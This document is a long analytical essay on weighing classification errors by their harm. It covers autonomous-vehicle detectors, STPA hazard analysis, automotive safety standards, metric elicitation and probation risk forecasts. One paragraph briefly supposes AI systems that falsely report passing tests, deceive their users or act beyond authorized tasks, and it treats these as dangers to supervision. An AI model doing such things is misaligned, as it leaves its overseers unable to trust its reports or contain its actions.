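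One test of the method used electricity scheduling, where costs are easier to state. The model forecasts demand for each hour of the next day, and an operator uses the forecast to schedule generation. A shortage cost 100 times as much as an equal surplus. The model trained on these costs made larger forecasting errors than a conventional one, but its schedules cost 38.6% less. They cost only 8.6% less than those from a model whose training examples were weighted by cost, so simple weighting achieved most of the gain.

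In Donti and colleagues' tests, conventional training did best when the model could represent the true pattern exactly. This agrees with Dmochowski and colleagues' result that taking the consequences of errors into account during training helps most when a model is too simple for its task. A detector trained by its effect on the planner would also be suited to one planner, and engineers might have to retrain it whenever they changed that planner.

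### What the score takes over from the planner

These methods all assume that the planner responds correctly to correct information. If it doesn't, the score is wrong. Uber's software in 2018 didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Even if it had labeled the woman in Tempe correctly, it might have predicted that she would stay out of the car's lane. The plans with and without the misclassifications would then have been similar, so the errors would have counted as harmless under a planner-aware score.

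Guo and colleagues found a clear case of this in PKL. They surrounded the car with phantom vehicles 3 metres away. Ten phantoms gave a PKL of 217 and thirty gave 179, so adding twenty false detections improved the score. They suggest that the planner searches for a way through moderate traffic but stops searching when there is too much. The planner also isn't given the car's route, so at an intersection it may lack the information to choose between turning left and right.

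Philion and colleagues claim only that their planner is good enough to reflect what matters in driving. Li and Yang accept that engineers must verify a planner before using it to score anything, and report that theirs drove about 111 miles between human interventions in large cities. That distance is a reasonable test of ordinary driving, but it is little evidence of how the planner ranks rare and severe errors, which matter most for safety.

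A score also holds for only one planner. In one of Li and Yang's examples, a car travelling at 14 m/s fails to detect a stationary obstacle. If the car brakes at no more than 4 m/s², the error does the most harm when the obstacle is 30 metres ahead, because the car would have had just enough room to stop. At 20 metres, it would have hit the obstacle even if it had detected it. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² could have stopped within about 20 metres, so for that car the same error matters at 20 metres too.

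Li and Yang reply that this isn't necessarily a drawback, provided that engineers compare only scores from the same planner. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) argue in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* that perception and decision-making can be adequate only in combination, which is a good reason to agree. A score that was the same for both cars would be wrong about at least one of them. This dependence on the planner is still inconvenient for a supplier that sells one detector to several carmakers, and it makes old scores obsolete when the planner changes.

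Some researchers therefore leave the planner out and estimate danger from physics or simple rules. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes measuring the effort a car would need to avoid a collision after each error. *EPSM* (2025) estimates the severity of a possible collision from the type of object, and *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) counts only visible objects that could affect the plan. These scores apply to more vehicles, but they again require people to make choices by hand, which using the planner was supposed to avoid.

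The planner doesn't remove those choices entirely. Li and Yang's utility function has terms for smooth motion, distance from obstacles, obeying traffic rules and making progress, and engineers had to set or tune their weights. Ivanovic and Pavone learn the weights from human drivers, but they still choose the terms, and ordinary driving includes few crashes, so it provides little data on how bad a crash is. Li and Yang can fairly answer that a car with such a planner needs a utility function anyway, so the score requires no additional guesses.

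However, a function that leads to good decisions may still measure harm poorly, as Elkan showed with the German credit data. Suppose the penalty for braking in the cone example is 12 instead of 5. The error then does no harm because the car drives on anyway, but the margin still falls by 10 and the score doesn't change. Similarly, if the car had detected the obstacle 20 metres ahead and braked at once at 4 m/s², the collision would have happened at 6 m/s instead of 14. The miss is harmless only if the two collisions are equally bad, which the people who write the utility function have to decide.

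Finally, the score covers only the planner's output, so it doesn't reflect whether a separate emergency brake is switched on or an operator is watching the road. At Kenwood High School there was no planner to run, because people decided what to do about the alert.

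## The view that safety must be specified for the whole system

Planner-aware scoring starts with the detector's errors and follows them as far as the planner. Safety engineers work in the opposite direction. They start with the losses people want to avoid, ask how the whole system could cause them, and only then decide how well the detector must perform.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pioneered this approach for software-controlled systems. The review *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes her main point from her book *Engineering a Safer World*: "Safety is a system property, not a component property."

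### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

A component is reliable if it keeps meeting its specification, and a system is safe if it doesn't cause losses, such as deaths or damaged property. Leveson argues that reliable components don't guarantee a safe system, because many accidents come from the way components interact.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also normally gave false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent, but the software's requirements didn't mention this. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The mission failed even though the sensors worked as expected and the software met its requirements.

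A less serious case happened on car ferries in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a moving ferry meet that condition, so the devices worked as the company intended and disabled them. The disabled cars blocked the ferries until tow trucks arrived.

Components can also fail without causing an accident, as when a detector misses a parked car in a side street.

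Engineers can find an aircraft's weight by adding up the weights of its parts. They can combine failure rates in a similar way if the parts fail independently. Leveson and Thomas point out that such methods work only if each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole and there is no feedback between parts. They call safety an emergent property because it arises from how the parts interact, so adding up separate analyses of the parts can give the wrong answer.

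Leveson's argument applies even more strongly to learned components, because it is often unclear whether they meet their specification. The National Academies committee notes that a learned component has no written functional specification, only a set of training examples. If a detector misses a pedestrian in a posture that the examples didn't include, engineers can't tell from the examples whether it has failed. To decide whether the miss is acceptable, they have to consider what the car does next.

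*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's ideas to AI. One of its examples is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Engineers may adjust the model until its predictions meet some measure of fairness. But police who already patrol certain neighbourhoods too heavily may still make more arrests there, and these arrests become training data for the next model. Testing only the model's predictions wouldn't reveal this feedback.

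Dobbe also discusses a 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck crossing the highway and the Tesla's driver died. He suggests either ensuring that the vision system can detect such predictable situations or allowing drivers to use it only where its errors can't lead to a hazard. Restricting its use would reduce the harm of a missed truck without changing the vision system.

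Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, based partly on an automated risk classification. Many families fell deep into debt and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the designers' model of the system should have included the effect of a wrong classification on a family. They would then have seen the need for a proper way to contest an accusation. As at Kenwood High School, much of the harm of a false positive came from the procedure that followed it.

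The National Academies committee similarly expects that learned perception will never be perfect and that the rest of the design must allow for its errors. If a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, for example, it should slow down and move closer until it can. The committee treats a detector's target accuracy as a compromise between the cost of collecting more data, the remaining error rate and the cost of dealing with errors elsewhere in the system. The same detector can therefore be good enough for one car and inadequate for another.

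### The steps of a hazard analysis

Leveson's method for finding such problems is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It has five main steps.

1. **Losses.** The people with a stake in the system list what they can't accept, such as deaths, damage to a vehicle or a leak of private data.
2. **Hazards.** The analysts list the states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. "Two aircraft are too close together" is a hazard. "The brakes have failed" is only a possible cause of one.
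3. **Control structure.** They draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to each part of the system, and what information comes back. It includes people and organizations as well as software.
4. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command, they look for situations in which it would create a hazard. A command can be missing, present when it shouldn't be, badly timed, or too short or too long.
5. **Causes.** They ask why each unsafe action might happen. A sensor may give wrong information, for instance, or the software may have the wrong requirements. They also ask how a correct command might go unexecuted.

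Hazards differ from harm because designers control only part of what leads to a loss. They can't control whether the wind carries a radioactive release towards a town, but they can try to prevent the release, so the release is the hazard. In terms of the formula H(π(ŷ, c), s), analysts need only identify the states s that could lead to unacceptable harm and find ways to keep the system out of them, without calculating the harm H in every state.

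Leveson and Thomas illustrate unsafe control actions with an aircraft's automatic brakes. If the brakes don't come on after landing, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. If they come on during a normal takeoff, the aircraft may be unable to reach flying speed but already moving too fast to stop on the remaining runway. Leveson and Thomas note that engineers would never include a command that was always unsafe, so the analysis must state the context that makes each control action unsafe.

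### Analysing an emergency brake

In *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA*, Sharma, Flores and colleagues (2019) applied the method to automatic emergency braking in a self-driving car. They considered collisions with movable and immovable objects, and injuries to passengers without a collision. The hazards included coming too close to an object ahead and braking so hard that passengers could be hurt.

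In their control structure, the emergency braking software receives information about the car and its surroundings from sensors and sends commands to the brakes. It acts unsafely if it fails to brake, or brakes too weakly, when an object is so close that a collision is imminent. One possible cause is a perception error that makes the software predict the wrong path for an object, so the object comes closer than expected.

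These examples concern too little braking. The same method also covers needless braking, as an extended version of their analysis shows.

| Unsafe action | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The car doesn't brake | A pedestrian is in its path and it has just enough room to stop | It comes too close to the pedestrian |
| The car brakes hard | The road ahead is clear and a truck is close behind | It comes too close to the truck |
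| The car brakes too late | A pedestrian is in its path and it no longer has room to stop | It comes too close to the pedestrian |
| The car releases the brakes too soon | It is still moving towards the pedestrian | It comes too close to the pedestrian |

If the detector misses a pedestrian, the car may not brake, and if it reports an obstacle that isn't there, the car may brake hard on a clear road. Suppose the engineers guard against false reports by letting the car brake only after the detector reports an obstacle in three consecutive images. At ten images a second, the third comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time. With the reaction time and braking assumed in the earlier example, the car then needs another 20.7 metres to stop. At 50 km/h, the detector must therefore report a pedestrian in the car's path in three consecutive images, starting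 when she is at least 23.5 metres away.

The requirement changes if the engineers change the speed or the rule for confirming an obstacle.

| Speed | Images needed before braking | Distance at which detection must start |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 3 | 23.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 6 | 27.7 m |
| 30 km/h | 3 | 10.8 m |

Waiting for six images would filter out more phantom detections, but the detector would have to find pedestrians about 4 metres farther away. Uber's one-second delay before the Tempe crash involved a similar trade-off, because it reduced needless braking but made necessary braking late. Listing both unsafe actions in one table makes the conflict easier to notice.

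A detector that first finds the pedestrian at 15 metres meets the requirement at 30 km/h but not at 50 km/h. One that misses her at 40 metres but finds her in every image taken within 25 metres meets it at both speeds, although an ordinary score would count all the earlier misses as errors.

For some hazards, no requirement on the detector would help. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car will hit her even if the detector reports her at once. Engineers could prevent this by making the car slow down whenever parked vehicles block its view.

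### Severity in the road-vehicle standards

Carmakers already assess severity for the whole vehicle. Under ISO 26262, the international standard on faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, engineers consider what a fault could make the car do, such as brake without reason on a motorway. They rate each event on three scales.

- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening injuries that people may not survive.
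- Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and measures how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous.
- Controllability runs from C0, generally controllable, to C3, difficult or impossible to control.

The ratings determine how strictly the engineers must guard against the fault, from level A to level D, the strictest. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's table for severity, exposure and controllability ratings of at least 1. The table gives the same results as adding the three ratings. A total of 7 means level A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. A total of 6 or less means QM (quality management), for which the standard sets no special safety requirements.

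The failure of both rear lights, for example, is level A, and an airbag that inflates for no reason is level D. So a component's level depends on what its faults could make the vehicle do and whether a driver could still prevent the harm. Abbaspour and colleagues point out that the levels of some systems may rise as cars become more automated, because drivers will be less able to intervene.

A learned detector can cause an accident without any fault in this sense. The camera, computer and code may all work as designed while the detector fails to recognize a pedestrian in bright glare. ISO 21448 covers such performance limits, along with foreseeable misuse by drivers. It requires engineers to assess the remaining risk of any hazard whose severity and controllability are both rated above zero, and to justify accepting that risk. They may argue, for instance, that the system is at least as safe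 as a competent human driver.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI. Engineers derive safety requirements for the AI system from those for the vehicle, and link each one to requirements on the training and test data. They must also monitor the AI system in use and approve it again after any modification. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. The National Academies committee explains that evidence and reasoning must support every claim in it, including those about the design, the tests and the measures against each risk.

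Abbaspour and colleagues, of the chipmaker Qualcomm, argued in February 2026 that engineers wrongly treat a QM rating as proof that a component can't cause harm. Their example is a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. Learned perception helps the system determine whether the car is on a suitable road. If the car is on a similar road next to the motorway, the software may misidentify that road as the motorway and offer hands-off driving. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

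They rated this event S2, E2 and C2 under ISO 26262. The total is 6, so the function is QM. They recorded it as not safety-relevant because the driver is responsible for checking the road. But S2 and C2 are both above zero, so ISO 21448 still requires assessing the remaining risk.

The example shows that a low rating under one standard doesn't make a component harmless. It is weaker evidence that such components often cause unacceptable risks, because Abbaspour and colleagues constructed the case and assumed, rather than measured, that the remaining risk was too high. The QM rating was also borderline. A driver whose hands are off the wheel may be slow to correct the steering, and a controllability rating of C3 would have raised the function to level A. Part of the problem may therefore be how engineers judge what drivers can do.

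### Whether a general-purpose model can be safe

To do a hazard analysis, analysts must know roughly what the system is for. The developer of a large language model often doesn't know this, because other companies will build the model into tutoring programs, coding tools and customer service, and some users will use it in ways nobody planned. In the formula for harm, the developer knows neither the rule π that turns the model's output into an action nor the context c.

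The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) concluded in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying a context. For example, a company may request a persuasive email for marketing, and a criminal may request one for phishing, which means tricking people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. The text can be innocent in both cases because the criminal can add the malicious link afterwards, so the model lacks the information to refuse only the criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for example in filters that scan incoming email.

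This argument, which is close to Leveson's, is strongest for misuse, because people who misuse a model can hide the context from it. It is less convincing for a model's own tendencies, some of which matter in almost every use. Every control structure relies on feedback. If a coding assistant falsely reports that its program passed all the tests, the engineer supervising it may release a program that doesn't work. A model that tends to deceive its users weakens human supervision wherever people rely on its reports. A model that goes beyond the tasks people have authorized undermines any safeguard that depends on it doing only those tasks. A developer doesn't need to know every future use to conclude that these tendencies make a model more dangerous.

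How much harm a model's tendency to deceive does still depends on the system around it. A deceptive model with access to a company's bank account could ruin the company, but the same model would only be a nuisance if all it could do was suggest film titles. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched for an AI research agent covers both the agent's error rate and the effects an error can have.

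Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "safe". Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no useful model is safe if "safe" means that it can't contribute to serious harm in any use. But "safe" can also mean less likely to cause harm across most uses, and developers can test for some of the relevant tendencies before release. Passing those tests doesn't show that a particular hospital or school can use the model safely.

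The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates both intended uses and models. Many of its rules for high-risk systems depend on the intended purpose, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and reduce the risks. Developers of general-purpose models must also give technical information to companies that build products on those models. This helps with the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because it passes knowledge of the model to the companies that know the context.

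### Hazards that nobody thought of

One objection to hazard analysis is that it depends on the foresight of the people who do it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that they had no systematic way to identify accidents and hazards and relied partly on brainstorming. They also left out variations in braking caused by the condition of the tyres. If worn tyres reduced the braking in the earlier example from 7 to 5 m/s², a car at 50 km/h would need detection to start at 29 metres instead of 23.5, so it could hit the pedestrian even if the detector met the original requirement.

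Learned components make foresight harder because their errors may come from the training data or the training process. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to such systems and found that only two modelled development as well as operation. Qi and colleagues proposed an extended method, DeepSTPA, that also covers data collection, training and the layers inside a neural network. When they applied it to an emergency braking system trained by trial and error, they found that developers might leave an important goal out of the reward function, which scores the system's behaviour during training.

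Qi and colleagues judged their method more comprehensive than ordinary STPA but slower and more difficult. They made this comparison themselves on a few qualitative scales and did not count how many real problems each method found. They also noted that a fuller list of causes would require experts in the type of learning involved, so the extended method still depends on who does the analysis.

Leveson and Thomas defend STPA by comparing it with older methods, many of which look for chains of component failures. They report that in every evaluation, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more. In some evaluations, an accident had already happened but the analysts hadn't been told about it, and only STPA found its cause. Blind tests like these are the best kind of evidence that a method can find the causes of accidents in advance. However, Leveson and Thomas developed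 and promote the method, and their handbook gives no figures for the comparisons.

The sociologist Charles Perrow took the objection further after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect each other quickly. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one makes the system more complex. In 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature at the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core.

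In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson accept Perrow's criticism of backup devices but reject his pessimism. Besides adding backups, engineers can simplify a system or leave more room between its parts, as air traffic controllers do by keeping aircraft far apart. They don't have to predict every accident either. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing every way a ship might sink.

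The lifeboat argument is persuasive for measures that work whatever the cause, such as a lower speed limit, but weaker for measures that depend on recognizing the danger first. A car could slow down for unfamiliar objects, for example, but it would need another learned component to recognize them as unfamiliar. The National Academies committee warns that developers can test such a component only on unfamiliar objects they have already thought of or collected, and can't check before deployment whether these resemble the ones the car will meet.

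The other three views also depend on foresight, because someone has to choose the penalties in a training loss, the event whose probability a model estimates, or the terms in a planner's utility function. Hazard analysis at least requires people to write down many of their assumptions, so that others can challenge them.

### The lack of a number to optimize

Hazard analysis also doesn't produce a loss function. For example, the statement that a car must not come too close to a pedestrian doesn't give engineers a number they can use to train a detector.

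STPA doesn't estimate probabilities either. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method, in which analysts list an unsafe action even if a safeguard would usually prevent the harm. Analysts can rank the results by the losses involved, but a company with a limited budget also needs to know which problems are likely. The exposure rating in ISO 26262 partly fills this gap.

Leveson and Thomas have good reason to distrust such estimates. The maker of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a battery cell would vent gas once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two of them malfunctioned within two weeks. Dobbe adds that a single objective function can hide danger, because it combines many risky situations into one number without anyone stating what those situations are or how to prevent them.

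However, engineers can use a hazard analysis to set numerical targets. The National Academies committee proposes dividing a system's operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and requiring lower error rates in scenarios where errors do more harm. Cost-sensitive training can then help the detector meet those targets. Error costs still enter the training loss, as the opposing view recommends, but they come from an analysis of the whole system. Someone still has to decide how much lower each error rate should be.

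Abbaspour and colleagues work backwards from a target for the vehicle, such as at most one undesired event, like a collision, per million kilometres. If tests show a higher rate, engineers tighten the requirements on the learned component and test again. They might require the software to have a confidence of 0.85, instead of 0.80, before it allows hands-off driving.

Such testing takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate of undesired events is below one per million kilometres, engineers would need about 3 million representative kilometres without one, and they might have to start again after a substantial change to the model. Testing the component alone is much quicker. Abbaspour and colleagues allow the component that recognizes suitable roads one false classification per ten hours of driving. At 100 km/h, that is one error per 1,000 kilometres, so the car can meet its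 target only if no more than one error in 1,000 leads to an undesired event. That proportion depends on how quickly drivers notice the mistake and what other safeguards the car has, which a test of the component can't measure.

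## Whether people can say what an error costs

All four views require someone to put numbers on harm. An engineer who weights errors by harm in the training loss needs a cost matrix before training begins. The user of a probability needs a decision threshold, which expresses the same cost ratio, but can choose it later and change it. A planner's utility function needs a weight for every term. Even a hazard analysis requires someone to decide how much lower the error rate should be where errors do more harm. If people can't supply good numbers, the problem is worst for the first and third views, because the guesses end up inside software, where the people affected can't easily find or correct them.

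### Finding the weights from choices

People are often inaccurate when they rate something on an absolute scale, as Hiranandani (2021) notes in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, so in metric elicitation they choose between two classifiers instead. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019) developed the method for problems with two classes in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*. The person sees each classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how many cases of each class it got right and wrong, and picks the better classifier. An algorithm infers from a series of these choices how heavily the person weighs each kind of error.

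The simplest version assumes that a classifier's value to the person is

a·TN + (1 − a)·TP,

where TP is the share of all cases that are positive and correctly flagged, and TN the share that are negative and correctly cleared. These two numbers are enough because every other positive case is a miss and every other negative case is a false alarm. A miss is then (1 − a)/a times as bad as a false alarm, and the person should want the classifier to flag a case when its probability is at least a. Finding the threshold they like best therefore reveals their weights.

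The search for that threshold works as follows.

1. Calculate the confusion matrix that a model produces at each of the thresholds 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
2. Ask the person to compare each matrix with the next one, which takes four questions.
3. As the threshold rises, the classifier's value to the person should rise to a single peak and then fall. Use the answers to decide whether the peak is in the lower, middle or upper half of the range.
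4. Repeat the procedure within that half until the range is narrower than a chosen tolerance, and take its midpoint as a.

Someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm has a = 0.1. In the first round they prefer 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1, so the search continues between 0 and 0.5. In the next round they prefer 0.125 to 0.25, which narrows the range to between 0 and 0.25. After five rounds, or 20 questions, the range is about 0.03 wide.

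Hiranandani and colleagues proved that the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, and that no method can improve on that rate. They also allowed for mistakes. Suppose the person may answer wrongly whenever two classifiers differ in value by less than δ. The recovered weights, on a slightly different scale from the one above, are then wrong by at most

√2·ε + (2/k₀)·√(2k₁δ),

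where ε is the tolerance, and k₀ and k₁ are lower and upper limits on how densely the cases' probabilities cluster around the person's best threshold. Asking more questions shrinks the first term but not the second. If few cases lie near the best threshold, k₀ is small, and moving the threshold hardly changes the confusion matrix. The person then has little to base a choice on.

The proof assumes that the person answers correctly except in near-ties and that the form of their preferences is known. In the simplest version, the hundredth miss must matter exactly as much as the first. Hiranandani's thesis extends the method to more complicated preferences, more than two classes and fairness between groups. Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, added considerations outside the confusion matrix, such as a model's monetary cost and its delay, and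 tested the method on synthetic data. But even with these additions, the person isn't told what happened after an error. Someone comparing two gun detectors would see how many false alarms each produced, but not whether a guard or armed police had responded.

### Ten people and a cancer test

The method's first user study came three years later. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, asked ten people to compare classifiers that label patients as at high or low risk of cancer. The classifiers were a single model with different thresholds, tested on about 350 cases from a standard breast cancer dataset. Charts showed the results per 100 patients. After the search finished, each person answered 15 more questions about random pairs, without being told it was over. The researchers then checked how often the recovered weights predicted these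 answers.

| Recovered a | Badness of a miss, relative to a false alarm | People | Later choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 31 | 2 | 87% and 100% |
| 0.125 | 7 | 3 | 87% to 93% |
| 0.141 | 6 | 3 | 87% to 100% |
| 0.328 | 2.0 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.359 | 1.8 | 1 | 87% |

For nine of the ten people, the weights matched at least 13 of the 15 later choices. In interviews afterwards, everyone said missing a cancer was worse than a false alarm, but nobody could say with full confidence how much worse. They agreed that comparing classifiers was easier than stating a number.

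This is encouraging, but the match rates are hard to interpret. Many random pairs may have been so unequal that almost any sensible weights would predict the choice. Ali and colleagues had no baseline and suggested asking people to guess the ratio directly, then testing how well the guess predicts their choices. The participants were aged 25 to 28 and highly educated, and half had no knowledge of healthcare, so the study can't show what doctors or patients would choose.

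The highest ratios are also rough. The search stopped when the range was narrower than 0.05, in practice about 0.03 wide. A recovered value of 0.031 therefore covers values from about 0.016 to 0.047, or ratios from 63 down to 20. At the other end of the table, the same width covers only ratios from 1.7 to 1.9. The method is least precise for people who consider one error far worse than the other, which is the usual situation in safety. Searching on the logarithm of the ratio would spread the precision more evenly, but people would still need to notice very small differences between classifiers.

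Participants said descriptions of the consequences of wrong predictions would have helped. Ali and colleagues recommended adding these, including the financial costs and emotional effects. Without descriptions, each participant had to imagine the consequences, so their weights may have differed because they imagined different hospitals rather than because they had different values.

### The ratio that Philadelphia chose

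Officials can sometimes estimate how much worse one error is than another. In 2005, Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department asked researchers to forecast which people under its supervision would be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. Most of its officers supervised 150 to 200 people each, and the department wanted to give those at highest risk closer supervision and more services. Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009), in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, report that officials considered missing an offender a very serious error. A false alarm did not especially trouble them, since the extra services might be a good idea anyway. "When pushed to quantify such judgements", they generally agreed that a miss was about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

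Only about 1% of the people later faced such a charge, so predicting that nobody would be charged was about 99% accurate. Logistic regression, a standard method, did little better and identified only one of the 322 offenders in the training data. The researchers then built the cost ratio into a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, and tested it on 33,190 other people.

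| | Forecast: no charge | Forecast: charge |
|---|---|---|
| No charge followed | 30,652 | 2,193 |
| A charge followed | 198 | 147 |

The random forest missed 57% of the offenders and wrongly flagged about 7% of everyone else. Logistic regression missed more than 99% of the offenders. Part of the improvement came from the more flexible method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio. Berk and colleagues also tried ratios from 7 to 12, and the results didn't change enough for the officials to object.

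However, the forecasts don't fit the officials' ratio. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the 147 correct forecasts justify at most 1,470 false alarms, but there were 2,193, so flagging nobody would have been better. The mismatch arose because Berk and colleagues adjusted the model until it made roughly ten false alarms for every miss, and the ratio between the numbers of errors isn't the same as the ratio between their harms. Under the officials' ratio, the department should flag anyone whose risk is at least 1 in 11, or about 9%, but only 6.3% of the people the model flagged were later charged. With a 9% threshold, the number of errors of each kind depends on how common the crime is and how well the model can predict it.

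The forecasts may still have been worthwhile. Fewer than half of Philadelphia's murders seemed to lead to an arrest, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. If the flagged group contained twice as many offenders, the benefit would have outweighed the harm even at 10 to 1. Or the officials may have cared more about misses than the number they gave under pressure implied. They found the results very promising, but if the charges are taken at face value, approving those results makes sense only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

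The officials also needed to know whether closer supervision would prevent crimes, and nobody yet knew. A miss is worse than a correct forecast only to the extent that supervision would have prevented the crime. Berk and colleagues called for a randomized trial to find out, and reported that some of the people identified had committed new crimes before the department could give them any meaningful help. If supervision prevented one murder in five, a correct forecast would be worth only a fifth as much as if it prevented them all, so officials with clear values could still have given the wrong ratio.

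A ratio also applies to only one use of the forecasts. Philadelphia's judges asked to use the forecasts in bail decisions as well. For someone on probation, a false alarm meant more meetings and services, but for someone awaiting trial it could mean jail. Using the same 10-to-1 ratio for bail would have treated these two outcomes as equally harmful.

The department later chose a lower ratio for its next tool, which treated a miss as 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism Risk* (2013). That tool forecast a wider range of serious crimes, including aggravated assault and arson, so a lower ratio was reasonable. But officials had also spent weeks studying caseloads and staffing before deciding that about 15% of people should count as high risk, so the new ratio may partly reflect how many people the officers could supervise closely.

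### Answers that change with the question

Experiments on gambling give a reason to doubt metric elicitation's assumption that people already have weights that careful questions can uncover. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, offered 261 male students pairs of bets. In each pair, one bet had a better chance of winning and the other had a larger prize. A pair might be a 90% chance of $4 and a 30% chance of $12. The students chose the bet they preferred and later stated a price for each bet separately. Those who had chosen the bet with the better chance of winning often put a higher price on the other one.

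These answers contradict each other, because someone who prefers the first bet should also value it more highly. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, whereas a choice has no natural starting point. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they reported the same reversals among casino gamblers, so the effect was not limited to students in a laboratory.

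By analogy, officials who must name a cost ratio may start from the most vivid number available, such as lives lost, while people comparing classifiers may pay more attention to how often each error happens. The two methods could therefore produce different ratios from the same person. Neither Ali and colleagues nor Berk and colleagues used both methods, so the size of any difference for classification errors is unknown. If the ratios conflict, the one based on choices seems the better guide, because the ratio is used to choose between classifiers. People making those choices still need a realistic description of the consequences.

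Wernick, Medlar and colleagues (2025) found other signs that people don't apply a fixed ratio. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, they asked 1,550 adults in Finland about airport security software that screens passengers for terrorists and other criminals. Each person read about a group of 200 passengers in which the software had raised between 1 and 30 false alarms and found between 0 and 4 real suspects. They then said whether they would prioritize catching criminals, even if that meant more false alarms, or the privacy of innocent passengers. The researchers inferred that someone who prioritized catching criminals after reading about ten false alarms would accept more than ten.

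From all the answers, the researchers estimated that people would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 passengers in air travel (12.9%) and 22 in sea travel (11.1%), although the consequences for innocent passengers were the same in both settings. People may expect more surveillance at an airport or think an attack on an aircraft would be worse, so the difference isn't necessarily a mistake. But it means a ratio from one setting may not hold in another, even when a false alarm has the same consequences.

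The number of real suspects had no detectable effect on the answers. Anyone who thought that catching one criminal justified, say, ten false alarms should have accepted more false alarms when the software found four criminals than when it found none. The range from 0 to 4 may have been too narrow to reveal such an effect. Still, the respondents seem to have expressed a general attitude towards security and privacy, which isn't enough to work out how many false alarms they thought catching one criminal justified. The estimates are also close to the largest number of false alarms that any respondent saw, so the exact figures depend on the statistical model.

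### Disagreement and absent parties

Even if each person had stable weights, engineers would still have to decide whose to use. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (Yokota and Nakao, 2025), 837 online workers in the United States each made 20 choices between imaginary models that predicted which job applicants an employer would hire. Yokota and Nakao used the choices to estimate how much each person valued seven measures of accuracy and fairness, then grouped people with similar priorities.

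The largest group, with 377 people, valued specificity (the share of unsuccessful applicants whom a model correctly predicts to be unsuccessful) and gave little weight to precision (the share of predicted hires who are actually hired). The second largest, with 368 people, had the opposite priorities. Averaging the two would produce weights that suit hardly anyone. The remaining 92 people formed three small groups with strong but conflicting views on fairness measures, and a simple average would have almost erased those views.

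Some of this disagreement may be noise. Twenty choices is a small sample for estimating seven weights, and false alarms lower both specificity and precision, so the method could easily assign a person's dislike of false alarms to the wrong measure. The two large groups had similar backgrounds. Employers made up 55% of one and 51% of the other, so asking a representative employer and a representative employee wouldn't have revealed the division.

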